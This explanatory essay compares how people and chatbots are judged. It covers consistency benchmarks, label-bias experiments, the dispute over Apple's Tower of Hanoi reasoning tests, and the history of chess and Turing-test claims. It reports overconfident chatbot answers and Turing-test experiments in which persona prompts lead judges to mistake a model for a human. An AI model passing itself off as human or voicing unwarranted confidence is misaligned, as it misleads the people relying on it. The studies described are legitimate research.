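The 86% score has no human equivalent, because each person answered each question only once. If people had a 90.8% chance of being right each time and their mistakes were independent, they would get 16 out of 16 about 21% of the time (0.908^16 ≈ 0.21). That is almost certainly too low, since somebody who understands a question will usually get it right again. The same calculation gives 70% for the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, which actually scored 92%.

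People also can't score higher on the consistency test than on a single try, because anyone who gets all 16 answers right must have got the first one right. If 90.8% is accurate for a single try, people would score between about 21% and 90.8% on the consistency test. GPT-6.2 Astra's 92% is therefore probably better than people would manage, and the 86% average may be too, although it sounds like a weakness.

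Consistency still matters to anyone who wants to leave a chatbot unsupervised, because one wrong step can ruin a long task. Kelly and colleagues expect people to eventually demand consistency even on tasks that are hard for humans. That would be a higher standard than humans meet, but someone relying on an unsupervised system could have good reason to set it.

People and models also found different questions difficult. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. The models had more trouble counting objects and reading text in pictures, which people found easy, and 73% of their wrong answers came from misreading an image. But some of the people's mistakes looked like a chatbot's. When asked about an event that never happened, three out of four people named a real treaty.

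### The same answer with a different label

A more direct test for a double standard is to give people identical answers and change only the supposed author. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (2024), Reis, Reis and Kunde did this with 2,280 people in two studies. Everyone read the same medical advice, attributed to a physician, an AI, or a physician working with an AI. People rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic when they thought an AI was involved, even alongside a physician, and they were less willing to follow it.

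Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*. Across nine studies, 6,282 people received supportive replies about their own emotional experiences. An AI wrote all the replies, but people found them more empathetic and supportive when told that a human had written them. This is weaker evidence of a double standard, because part of the value of sympathy is that somebody cares, and the label affects whether people believe that somebody does.

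*People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports an experiment with 4,976 people in Britain and the United States. Labelling a news headline "AI-generated" made people think it was less accurate and made them less willing to share it, whether it was true or false and whether a person or an AI had written it. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline "false".

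People who saw the AI label assumed that no human had supervised the writing. If they believed that unsupervised AI makes more mistakes, it was reasonable for them to trust the headline less when they couldn't check it. The label was misleading when a person had written the headline, but readers may have held AI and people to the same standard and guessed that the AI was less likely to meet it.

These experiments also measured opinions of an answer as a whole, not reactions to a mistake. To test whether people judge chatbots' mistakes more harshly, researchers would have to show the same wrong answer labelled as a chatbot's and as a person's, point out the error, and ask how much it matters. Research on algorithm aversion did study reactions to errors, but those errors were in numerical forecasts made long before modern chatbots.

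People can be too lenient when answers aren't labeled as coming from a person or an AI. In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (2025), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues asked 300 people to judge medical answers from doctors and from an AI. They couldn't reliably tell the two apart. They rated even the AI answers that physicians had marked as inaccurate about as highly as the doctors' answers, and many said they would follow that inaccurate advice.

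### Reasons for a stricter standard

A chatbot's mistake can reach millions of people, while a doctor misinforms only their own patients, but this doesn't by itself justify asking for a lower error rate from the chatbot. Its correct answers reach just as many people. If a chatbot and a doctor are wrong equally often and their mistakes are equally harmful, the average user faces the same risk from either. Having many users is a good reason to test a chatbot thoroughly, since testing costs very little per user.

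The argument is stronger when the chatbot makes the same mistake every time. A second doctor may catch a diagnosis that the first one missed, but a patient who asks the same chatbot again, or tries another company's, may get the same wrong answer. In *Humanity's First Exam*, roughly half of the shortfall in consistency came from questions that a model failed on all six tries, and models from different companies often failed on the same ones. The other half came from answers that varied between tries, which a user might notice by asking again.

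As with driverless cars, one update can correct a shared mistake everywhere at once. This helps only after somebody notices the mistake.

Critics also object that chatbots sound sure of themselves when they are wrong. The EBU and BBC list an over-confident tone among chatbots' faults. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a benchmark of 2,500 very difficult academic questions, provides good evidence of this from early 2025. It asked models how confident they were in their answers. A well-calibrated model is right nine times out of ten when it is 90% sure, but these models' confidence differed from their accuracy by more than 70 percentage points on a standard measure.

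Newer models differ in how often they hedge when they're wrong. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of their wrong answers, compared with 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. An AI judge produced these figures, and a second one put Anthropic's at 26%. Kelly and colleagues didn't check how often the models hedged when they were right, so hedging may not have been a useful warning of a mistake.

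The surveys of drivers showed that people are overconfident too, so false confidence alone doesn't separate chatbots from people. It is a reason to expect a chatbot to admit uncertainty, as a good doctor should, but that is different from expecting it to make fewer mistakes.

A chatbot's mistakes may also be harder for users to spot. One sign of this is that participants rated inaccurate AI advice highly. Another is that about 40% of the failures in *Humanity's First Exam* were near misses, either off by one or wrong in a single element. But readers can't easily spot errors in newspapers either, which is why Maier had to ask the people in the stories whether reporters had got anything wrong.

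A chatbot's strengths, unlike a person's, are a poor guide to its weaknesses. People who can solve hard logic problems can nearly always count the keys on a ring, so it is natural to assume the same of a chatbot. Kelly and colleagues found that the kinds of question that were easiest for people tended to be the hardest for models. Users can therefore misjudge when to double-check a chatbot's answer, even if it makes fewer mistakes overall than a person would. This justifies a stricter standard for tasks that look too easy to need checking, though clear warnings about known weaknesses might do as much good.

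Finally, a doctor, unlike a chatbot, can lose their licence over a serious mistake. But professional accountability does not always work well. The American Society of Professional Journalists tells its members to "admit mistakes and correct them promptly", according to Nieman Reports. Maier later found that ten American newspapers corrected fewer than 2% of the articles with factual errors, Slate reports.

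A company can also be accountable for its chatbot even though the chatbot can't be. Governments could make companies correct known errors and compensate people who are harmed, as Koopman and Widen propose for driverless cars. If nobody is accountable for a chatbot's mistakes, that is a strong reason to keep a doctor responsible for the final diagnosis. It is a weaker reason to reject a chatbot that gets more diagnoses right than the doctor, because the doctor's mistakes can harm a patient even if the patient can sue.

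## Do tests of chatbot reasoning ask for more than people can do?

When a chatbot fails a reasoning test, critics often conclude that it can't reason, without checking whether people would pass. In one language test, people got instructions and practice but the models didn't, and the models caught up once they got comparable help. A test that Apple published in June 2025 included some puzzles that nobody could solve and others far too long for most people to solve in their heads. But the models also failed on puzzles that a patient person with pen and paper could probably solve.

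### An exaggerated idea of human thought

The philosopher Cameron Buckner named one such mistake "anthropofabulation" in a 2013 paper on comparisons between species. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes it as defining a mental ability in human terms while exaggerating how good humans are at it. Suppose a researcher decides that an ape can plan only if it compares every option before acting. The ape would fail this test, but so would nearly everyone, because people make everyday choices, such as which sandwich to buy, without comparing every option.

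Buckner later extended the warning to machines. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) repeats his advice that researchers comparing people with neural networks, the kind of program behind chatbots, should learn from psychologists who study animals.

The linguist Noam Chomsky drew a useful distinction between competence and performance in 1965, and the psychologist Chaz Firestone applied it to machines in 2020. Competence is the underlying knowledge or ability, and performance is what somebody does on a particular test. A nervous student may fail an exam despite knowing the material, and a cheat may pass without knowing any of it. An animal that sees a mark on its face in a mirror may ignore the mark because it doesn't recognise itself, or because the mark doesn't bother it.

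Millière and Rathkopf think that AI researchers apply this distinction mostly in one direction. Researchers readily suspect that a system with a good score lacks the ability being tested, but rarely that a system with a bad score has it. Millière and Rathkopf use the term "anthropocentric bias" for judging machines by human standards without good reason, and describe two forms of it.

"Auxiliary oversight" means assuming that a failure always shows a lack of the ability being tested, when it may have another cause. For example, a researcher can test a model's grammar by asking it whether "Every child has studied" is better than "Every child have studied", or by checking which sentence the model gives a higher probability. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank found that models often do better on the second test, so answering questions about grammar seems to be an extra difficulty. A model may also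 fail a problem when it has to answer at once, but solve it when it can write out its working.

"Mechanistic chauvinism" means dismissing a machine's method because people do the same task differently. A model can add if it has learned a general method for adding, even one that no school teaches. Memorising a huge table of sums isn't enough, because the model will fail on any sum that isn't in the table.

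A determined defender of chatbots could blame every failure on some obstacle. To check whether the obstacle caused the failure, researchers can remove it and run the test again.

### Nested sentences

In 2023, the AI researcher Andrew Lampinen used a test of nested sentences, which have one clause inside another. In "The boxes that the woman near the windows carries are heavy", the verb "carries" has to match "woman", not the closer "windows", and "are" has to match "boxes", eight words earlier. A year before, Yair Lakretz and colleagues had reported that people handled difficult nested sentences better than language models did.

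According to Millière and Rathkopf, the people in that comparison had received substantial instructions, training and feedback, while the models had been given only the sentences, with nothing to show what the task was. Lampinen added a few worked examples before the test sentences as a substitute for the people's preparation. The models then did as well as people or better, and also handled deeper nesting than the people had faced.

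The examples given to the models and the training given to the people could both have taught the grammar instead of revealing what they already knew, so this possibility doesn't justify the original comparison. A few examples are also very little to learn a rule of English from. The first result still matters to people who use a model without giving it examples, but it was poor evidence that models lacked an ability that people have.

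### The Tower of Hanoi

The dispute over Apple's paper is harder to settle. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, on four puzzles that could be made gradually larger. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, which has three pegs and a stack of discs on the first, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the whole stack to the third peg, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one.

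Let M(n) be the fewest moves that n discs need. The largest disc can't move until all the others are on the spare peg, which takes M(n − 1) moves. Moving the largest disc takes one more, and putting the others back on top of it takes M(n − 1) again:

M(n) = 2 × M(n − 1) + 1

One disc needs 1 move, two need 3, three need 7, and n discs need 2^n − 1, so each extra disc roughly doubles the number of moves. The table shows how long the answer would be at about ten tokens per move (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write). It also shows how long a person would take at 3.6 seconds per move, the average pace in a study of people solving four discs.

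| Discs | Fewest moves | Tokens to list them | A person's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 2 minutes |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 15 minutes |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 1 hour |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | 33 hours |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 10.5 million | 44 days |

The models had to list every move, and a program checked the lists. One illegal move made an answer wrong, though it didn't have to be the shortest possible solution. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five discs and almost never succeeded with eight. The other reasoning models collapsed similarly, but at different points.

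Two other findings troubled Shojaee and colleagues more than the low scores. Beyond a certain puzzle size, the models wrote out less reasoning, although they had plenty of room for more. When the prompt included a step-by-step method for solving the puzzle, the models failed at about the same point as without it. They conclude that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

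### The reply and the counter-reply

Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, and credited Anthropic's model Claude Opus with most of the writing. The clearest error Lawsen identified was in another of the puzzles, River Crossing. Pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with somebody else's agent unless their own agent is there too. If the boat holds three people, the puzzle can't be solved for six or more pairs. Apple's researchers had included these unsolvable versions and marked the models wrong for not solving them.

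Lawsen also argued that the longest Hanoi answers would exceed the models' output limits. A model limited to 64,000 tokens can list the moves for 12 discs but not for 15. Some models stopped before reaching their limit, and one wrote that it was stopping "to avoid making this too long". When Lawsen instead asked for a short program that prints the moves for 15 discs, several models nearly always got it right, though the number of trials was small.

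The objection about length explains less of the models' failure than it first seemed to. Lawsen first assumed that models wrote out the full list of moves again at every step, which would have used up the available space at six or seven discs, almost exactly where the models began to fail. Readers pointed out that the models don't work that way, and Lawsen corrected the calculation. In the revised reply, Lawsen accepts that most models collapsed well before reaching their length limits.

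Shojaee and colleagues then revised their paper, dropping Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 discs and River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. They also pointed out that with eight discs, the models typically made their first illegal move around move 40 of 255, long before they could run out of space. In River Crossing, the models failed with just three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025), an independent study, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on both puzzles. In Hanoi, the model had to give only a few moves at a time, continuing from where it had left off. It still failed consistently from about eight discs, so long answers can't have been the whole problem. But it reliably solved River Crossing with 100 pairs and a boat that held four. It also had little trouble when the boat held two, the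 size with which the models Apple tested had failed at three pairs. Apple's River Crossing result was therefore partly due to a mistake in the test and partly due to a weakness of particular models.

### Slips or bad reasoning?

A small, constant chance of a slip on each move is too simple an explanation for why models that know the method fail at eight discs. If a model solves five discs 95% of the time, it gets each of the 31 moves right about 99.8% of the time. At that rate it would solve eight discs, which take 255 moves, in about two attempts out of three (0.95^(255/31) ≈ 0.66), but Claude almost never did.

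Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose that small inaccuracies build up as a task gets longer, and that the model makes a mistake once their total crosses a threshold. With c for the number of steps and r for a model's level of noise, one simple case of their formula is:

accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(r × c²))

If r is 1 in 10,000, accuracy is 98% for 50 steps, 63% for 100 and 22% for 200. Accuracy can therefore drop steeply without any sudden change in how the model works.

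To test the idea on the Tower of Hanoi, they asked models for the first c moves of a ten-disc puzzle. They labelled the discs in random order so that a memorised answer would be useless, and gave the models an exact rule for every move. Accuracy fell just as it had in Apple's tests, and the formula fitted the results. Netrapalli works for Google DeepMind, which makes two of the three models they tested.

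Both teams found that giving models the method doesn't prevent the collapse, but they draw opposite conclusions. Raju and Netrapalli argue that a model with an exact rule to follow doesn't need to reason, so its failure must come from accumulated errors. Shojaee and colleagues count following a rule correctly as part of reasoning. We would normally call somebody who understands long division but slips in a 200-digit calculation careless, not illogical, which favours Raju and Netrapalli's view. But accumulated errors don't easily explain why Claude sometimes went wrong earlier with 12 discs than with ten.

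### Could people do it?

Shojaee and colleagues gave no human scores for their puzzles. Psychologists have long used the Tower of Hanoi to study people, but with far fewer discs. In *The Effect of Mode of Presentation on Tower of Hanoi Problem Solving*, Fansher, Shah and Hélie gave 138 students who didn't know the puzzle 15 minutes to solve it with four discs and another 15 to solve it with five. Some moved discs on a screen. Others had to keep track of the discs in their heads and dictate their moves. They had a picture of the starting position but couldn't write on it. If they forgot where the discs were, they could glance at the experimenter's screen.

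People who worked in their heads were less likely to finish the five-disc puzzle, which the researchers chose as the hard version after a pilot study. Many people have trouble with even four discs. In *Co-thought gesturing supports more complex problem solving*, 82% of participants solved the three-disc puzzle with essentially no wasted moves, but only 38% did so with four discs. Participants averaged 23 moves on the four-disc puzzle, which can be solved in 15.

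Eight discs, which take at least 255 moves, are therefore probably beyond most people who can't write anything down. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, conceded in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?* that many people get eight discs wrong. The blogger Sean Goedecke asked how many people could correctly work out a thousand moves. A writer who knows the method admitted in O'Reilly's *Hanoi Turned Upside Down* that he would surely get lost in the 32,767 moves needed for 15 discs.

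But a chatbot can refer back to everything it has written, so a closer comparison is a person who can write but has no discs or computer. On every other move, that person could shift the smallest disc one peg along, always in the same direction, and in between make the only legal move that leaves the smallest disc where it is. Most adults could probably keep this up for the 255 moves that eight discs require if they had an hour and a reason to care. A chatbot that fails at eight discs with the method in the prompt therefore has a real weakness, but failure at 15 isn't a weakness compared with people.

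Marcus thinks that human limits are irrelevant. People are bad at long, tedious calculations, which is why they invented calculators, and Marcus wants AGI to combine human adaptability with a computer's reliability. This standard is openly higher than human performance, which is reasonable for a machine that has to run something important. But failing to meet it isn't evidence that a model reasons worse than a person. It also seems odd to forbid the model to write a program if all that matters is a reliable answer.

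Shojaee and colleagues defend the ban on programs by comparing it to a maths exam, where the teacher already knows the answer and wants to see whether the student understands the method. This is a good reason to forbid looking up a finished solution, but a weaker reason to forbid a model from writing the program itself, since a correct general program is arguably better evidence of understanding than a list of 255 moves. Iman Mirzadeh, one of the paper's lead authors, told Marcus they were arguing that the models' written working "is not logical and intelligent", not that people have no limits. A score can't settle that claim, because it is about the working itself.

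### Longer tasks

Models soon got better at carrying out long series of steps. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with a number for each, then told them which words' numbers to look up and add to a running total. The task requires accuracy but no planning. DeepSeek-R1, one of the models in Apple's study, could carry out just over 100 steps in a single answer. Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432 and OpenAI's GPT-5 more than 2,100.

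The result shows how much a small gain in accuracy can achieve, but it doesn't show that GPT-5 could solve ten discs, because these steps aren't Hanoi moves. If a model has probability p of getting each step right and its mistakes are independent, it will finish a task of ln(0.5) ÷ ln(p) steps half the time. Raising p from 99% to 99.9% lengthens that task from about 69 steps to about 693. A test with one very long answer can therefore make a slightly unreliable model look incapable and exaggerate how much its slightly better successor has improved.

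By November 2025 a system built from language models had solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, more than a million moves, without a single error. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, split the puzzle into single moves and asked a model for each one separately. They asked repeatedly until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If the model is right with probability p and there is only one rival answer, the chance that the right answer wins is:

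1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

If each vote had a 99% chance of being right, requiring a lead of three votes on every move would give about a 34% chance of getting through all the moves, and requiring a lead of four would give about 99%. The researchers had divided up the task themselves, so the process was closer to an office where several clerks check every entry than to one chatbot solving the puzzle in one go.

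All of these results come from models released in 2025 or earlier, so they are weak evidence about what the best chatbots of late 2026 can do.

### Tests that flatter machines

*Machine Psychometrics* (2026) warns of two opposite errors. "Artificial Mind Blindness" is failing to notice abilities in a machine because it is unlike us, and "Artificial Mind Projection" is crediting a machine with a human-like mind because it is fluent. Trying to avoid one error can easily lead to the other.

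Memorised answers are a common reason for inflated scores. Shojaee and colleagues compared models on the 2024 and 2025 papers of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition. People did better on the 2025 paper, which suggests that it was easier, but the models did worse, most likely because answers to the 2024 paper had got into their training data. Models may also have memorised solutions to the Tower of Hanoi, which are all over the internet. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that River Crossing was harder for the models partly because larger versions are rare online.

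A machine can also match people on a test without having the ability that the score suggests. In 2015 DeepMind reported that a program had reached human level at the video game Breakout. Dileep George (2017), in *What Can the Brain Teach Us About Building Artificial Intelligence?*, reported that changing the brightness of the picture badly damaged the program's play but didn't affect people's. George would reserve "human-level" for tests in which a machine learns from few examples, copes with conditions unlike its training and handles new tasks. Coping with new conditions and handling new tasks are fair tests of whether an ability is general. Requiring the machine to learn from few examples is more debatable, because one that needed a million examples may still have learned a general skill.

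Comparison with a weak human baseline also makes machines look better than they are. The students in Fansher and colleagues' study took part for course credit, and anyone who knew the puzzle was excluded. That was sensible for studying how beginners learn, but such students would be a poor baseline for a model that has probably seen thousands of solutions. The time limit would matter as well, because eight discs take just over 15 minutes at 3.6 seconds per move, so the average person would run out of time even without making a mistake. Tools matter too, as the scores of Microsoft's doctors with and without reference materials showed.

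### What a fair comparison needs

A human score means little unless researchers report who took the test, how they were recruited, and whether they had any training. The number of people also matters, because small groups give very uncertain results. If three out of four people solve a problem, the true share of people who can solve it could be anywhere from 19% to 99%. If 75 out of 100 do, the range narrows to 65% to 83%.

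People and models should get the same practice and time, as well as the same instructions and tools, and researchers should report all four. For a model, time roughly corresponds to how much working it may write. Millière and Rathkopf add that motivation should match too, which makes pay important. An unpaid volunteer who gives up after 60 moves may be bored, and a model that stops to keep its answer short may be following a habit from its training, so stopping doesn't show that either couldn't continue. Paying people for correct answers and telling models to write the full list of moves, however long it gets, would deal with both problems.

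In a fair test using the Tower of Hanoi, researchers would teach a large group of adults the rule, give them paper and plenty of time, and pay them for each puzzle they solve. Models would get the same rule, enough room for the answer and no programming tools. The researchers would record whether each person or model finished and how many moves they made before the first mistake. In a second round, both people and models could use a computer.

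## What happened when machines passed the older tests of intelligence?

The argument over Apple's puzzles is about how high the bar is, but AI researchers have an older complaint that the bar moves. They say that whenever a machine does something that seemed to require intelligence, people decide it didn't require intelligence after all. The usual examples are chess and the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in a typed conversation. One well-known writer did change his mind about chess when a computer started beating the world champion, but other critics had played down such a victory decades earlier. Researchers have both raised and lowered the bar for the Turing test.

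### The AI effect

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, published *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* in 1950, before any computer could play a full game. He wrote that a good chess machine would force people either to admit that machines could think or "to further restrict our concept of 'thinking'".

Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI, thought people had repeatedly chosen to restrict the concept of intelligence. In *Machines Who Think* she described a "chorus of critics" who responded to each new success by denying that it was thinking. She also noticed an "odd paradox" in which other fields absorb the AI programs that work, leaving AI researchers with only the unsolved problems.

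The most famous version is a remark by the computer scientist Larry Tesler, usually quoted as "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet". That wording comes from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter's 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, which calls it "Tesler's Theorem". But in *CV*, a page listing his sayings, Tesler gives the remark, from about 1970, as "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". He was relying on memory, so nobody can be sure which wording is accurate.

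Hofstadter's wording is about what gets called AI, while Tesler's own is about what counts as intelligence. Engineers may stop calling text recognition "AI" once every scanner can do it, without thinking any less of it. This habit has weakened, since companies now advertise all sorts of ordinary software as AI. Tesler thought that many people define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence, so they don't call something intelligence if a machine or an animal can do it.

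Rodney Brooks, a robotics researcher at MIT, offered a different explanation in *Wired* in 2002. He said that each time researchers figure out a piece of intelligence, "it stops being magical" and people call it just a computation. Joseph Weizenbaum had made almost the same point in 1966 about his own chatbot, ELIZA, writing that a program's "magic crumbles away" once somebody explains plainly how it works.

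These remarks are weak evidence that anyone moved the goalposts, because they don't name a person who changed position. The writer Kevin Kelly didn't name anyone either when he claimed in a 2014 *Wired* article that "we" would once have said only a superintelligent AI could drive a car or win at chess, though only some people would have said that.

### Chess before and after Deep Blue

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, according to Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon*. The following year he, Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw wrote in *Chess-Playing Programs and the Problem of Complexity* that anyone who devised a successful chess machine "would seem to have penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor".

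Hofstadter made a more specific prediction in *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. He guessed that no program that only played chess would ever beat everyone. A program that could, he thought, would have general intelligence, and might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and wanted to talk about poetry. The computer scientist Ernest Davis recalled in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* that this had seemed far-fetched to him even in 1979, though he allowed that hindsight might be affecting his memory.

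IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997, but it could only play chess. A profile of Hofstadter excerpted by The Dish (2013) explains how it played. For each legal move, Deep Blue considered the opponent's replies, its own replies to those, and so on for six or more steps. It then scored each resulting position and chose the move that led to the best one. It could evaluate up to 330 million positions a second, while Kasparov looked at a few dozen before deciding.

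A rough calculation shows why speed alone wasn't enough. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so the number of positions to check is:

- six steps ahead: 35^6 ≈ 1.8 billion, or about six seconds at Deep Blue's top speed
- eight steps ahead: 35^8 ≈ 2.3 trillion, or nearly two hours

Chess programs avoid most of this work with alpha-beta search, which several people invented, including Simon and Newell. If a program finds one reply that ruins a move, it can skip the other replies to that move. In the best case, this cuts the work for eight steps to about 2 × 35^4 ≈ 3 million positions, which would take Deep Blue a hundredth of a second. None of this requires understanding poetry or anything else outside chess.

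Hofstadter had already changed his mind by then. In February 1996, Deep Blue won a game against Kasparov in an earlier match, though it lost the match. Hofstadter told the *New York Times*, "My God, I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't." He added that Kasparov might still be a deep thinker, but that a machine could bypass deep thought in chess, just as a plane can fly without flapping its wings. He was more dismissive in the later profile, saying, "Deep Blue plays very good chess—so what?"

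The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus was AI's best-known critic at the time, and people often remember him as claiming that computers would never play good chess. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 RAND report, he mocked Simon's forecast by pointing out that no program could yet play even amateur chess. Two years later an MIT program beat Dreyfus. He replied that he had been describing the programs of 1965, not predicting what later ones could do.

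Dreyfus thought that strong players see at once which part of the board matters, and he doubted that a program could replace this by counting out moves. Deep Blue proved him wrong about that. But in his 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do*, he classed chess as a formal game, separate from everyday activities such as understanding language. So he had never accepted chess as a test of general intelligence, and after Kasparov's defeat he argued that the result didn't vindicate AI.

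| | Before Deep Blue | After Deep Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Hofstadter | Only a generally intelligent program could beat everyone at chess | Chess doesn't require thought |
| Dreyfus | Chess is a formal game, unlike everyday understanding | The win doesn't show that AI has succeeded |
| John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence" | Chess is AI's fruit fly, a simple case for studying intelligence | Programmers had been breeding fruit flies for racing |

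Of the three, only Hofstadter clearly withdrew a test after a machine had started to pass it. He openly gave up a belief about chess instead of changing what he meant by intelligence. Bailey, in *Reframing the "AI Effect"*, would describe this as discovering that a narrow program can do a task thought to need human-level AI. Hofstadter still dropped the test, whether or not that discovery was a good enough reason to.

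The computer scientist Drew McDermott argued in the *New York Times* in 1997 that Deep Blue did think about chess. Denying it, he wrote, is like denying that a plane flies because it doesn't flap its wings. Hofstadter had used the same comparison to reach the opposite conclusion. Although they agreed about how the machine worked, they disagreed about whether "thinking" refers to the result or to the process that produces it.

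### What Turing proposed

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) wanted to replace the question "Can machines think?" with one that people could test. He began with a party game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would "decide wrongly as often" if a machine took the man's place.

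The pass mark is therefore how often people succeed at the game, not a fixed percentage. If men fooled interrogators in 40% of games, a machine would have to fool them in about 40% too. Later in the article, Turing describes the machine's opponent as a man, which suggests the version most researchers now use, in which a machine and a person both claim to be human.

Turing gave sample questions and answers. The respondent declines to write a sonnet about the Forth Bridge because it "never could write poetry". It takes 15 seconds to find a checkmate in a chess problem. It pauses for about 30 seconds before adding 34,957 and 70,764 to get 105,621, which is wrong by 100. Chess was only one topic among many, so a machine like Deep Blue would have failed as soon as the interrogator changed the subject.

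He also made a forecast that people often mistake for the pass mark. He expected that in about fifty years, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes, so the machine would fool people at least 30% of the time. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) is among the sources that point out this figure was never part of the test.

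Turing also predicted that by the end of the twentieth century people would be able to speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". He therefore expected the meaning of "thinking" to expand to include machines, which is the reverse of the AI effect.

But he also expected resistance. Later in the article he listed things that critics claimed no machine would ever do, such as be kind, have a sense of humour, tell right from wrong, fall in love or "enjoy strawberries and cream". He noticed that these critics accepted everything machines had already done but still insisted that "you will never be able to make one to do X". Anyone who says today that a chatbot can't really be kind or fall in love is repeating an objection that is more than 75 years old.

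### Early claims of success

The Loebner Prize, an annual contest held from 1991 to 2019, rewarded the program its judges found most humanlike. Somebody won every year, however unconvincing the programs were. The organisers reserved larger prizes for a program that judges couldn't tell from a person, and nobody ever won those.

In June 2014 the University of Reading announced that a chatbot named Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test at an event in London. The program posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, so judges could excuse its poor English and gaps in knowledge. It convinced 10 of 30 judges, or 33%, that it was human in five-minute conversations. The organisers had used Turing's 30% forecast as the pass mark, which is much easier to meet than being indistinguishable from a person. With only 30 judges, the program's true success rate could have been anywhere from 19% to 51%, so it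 may not have reached even that 30%.

Large language models made the question more serious. In October 2023, the cognitive scientists Jones and Bergen reported in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* on an online game in which each player talked to either a person or a program and judged which it was. This is simpler than Turing's game, in which the player questions both. With the instructions that worked best, OpenAI's GPT-4 passed for human in 49.7% of games, while real people did so in 66%. Jones and Bergen concluded that GPT-4 fell short of the human baseline.

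Seven months later they reached the opposite conclusion from very similar figures. In Jones and Bergen (2024), *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, judges rated GPT-4 as human 54% of the time and real people as human 67%. The paper calls this the first robust demonstration that a machine had passed a two-player Turing test. But the two percentages would have been about equal if judges had been unable to tell the difference. If half the conversations were with people, judges were right about 57% of the time, the average of 67% correct for people and 46% correct for GPT-4. The same calculation gives about 58% for the earlier study.

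The 2024 experiment was randomised and preregistered, so its figures are more trustworthy. But its design doesn't explain why a model that had "fallen short" with a gap of 16 points should pass with a gap of 13. The same two people had in effect lowered the standard in the machine's favour.

### The three-party experiment

Jones and Bergen's next study avoided this problem by using three participants, as Turing had suggested. They released it in 2025 and published it in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in May 2026. Dolan (2026) reports in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* that each judge used a split screen to chat with a person and a program at the same time for five minutes. The judge knew that exactly one of them was human and had to pick which. If the two were indistinguishable, judges would pick the program as the human half the time.

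The researchers ran the game with 126 students at the University of California San Diego and then with 158 people recruited online. The program did best when instructed to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and slang. With this persona, judges chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5, rather than the real person, as the human 73% of the time.

As one control, the researchers included ELIZA, a much simpler program from the 1960s, to check that judges could recognise an obvious machine. As another, they gave GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1 a version of the instructions with no persona. In a later experiment with 205 new participants, they extended the conversations to 15 minutes and used GPT-5. The table compares the results with Turing's forecast and with the stricter standard of being indistinguishable from a person.

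| Program | Judges chose it as the human | At least 30%? | At least 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5 with persona, 15 minutes | 59% | Yes | Yes |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 56% | Yes | Yes |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 38% | Yes | No |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | Yes | No |
| ELIZA | 23% | No | No |
| GPT-4o | 21% | No | No |

Even without a persona, GPT-4.5 would have passed under the rule the University of Reading used in 2014. Jones and Bergen counted that result as a failure in 2025, so their standard was higher than Reading's. It was also closer to Turing's original question.

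The main reason for caution is the persona, which doubled GPT-4.5's score without making the model more capable. GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, a far less advanced program. Judges mostly made small talk, and they tended to take typing mistakes and gaps in knowledge as signs of a human. Turing's imaginary respondent, which got a sum wrong and refused to write a sonnet, would have seemed human by those standards. In UC San Diego's own account, *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen suggests that models can appear human but are worse at working out how to do so themselves.

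### Repeating the test

A Finnish experiment in May 2026 cast doubt on that last point. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, described the experiment to a chatbot, asked it to suggest instructions for a convincing imitator, and used its answer almost unchanged rather than writing a persona themselves. The chatbot suggested a Finnish student or young worker who types quickly on a phone, forgets details and avoids lists.

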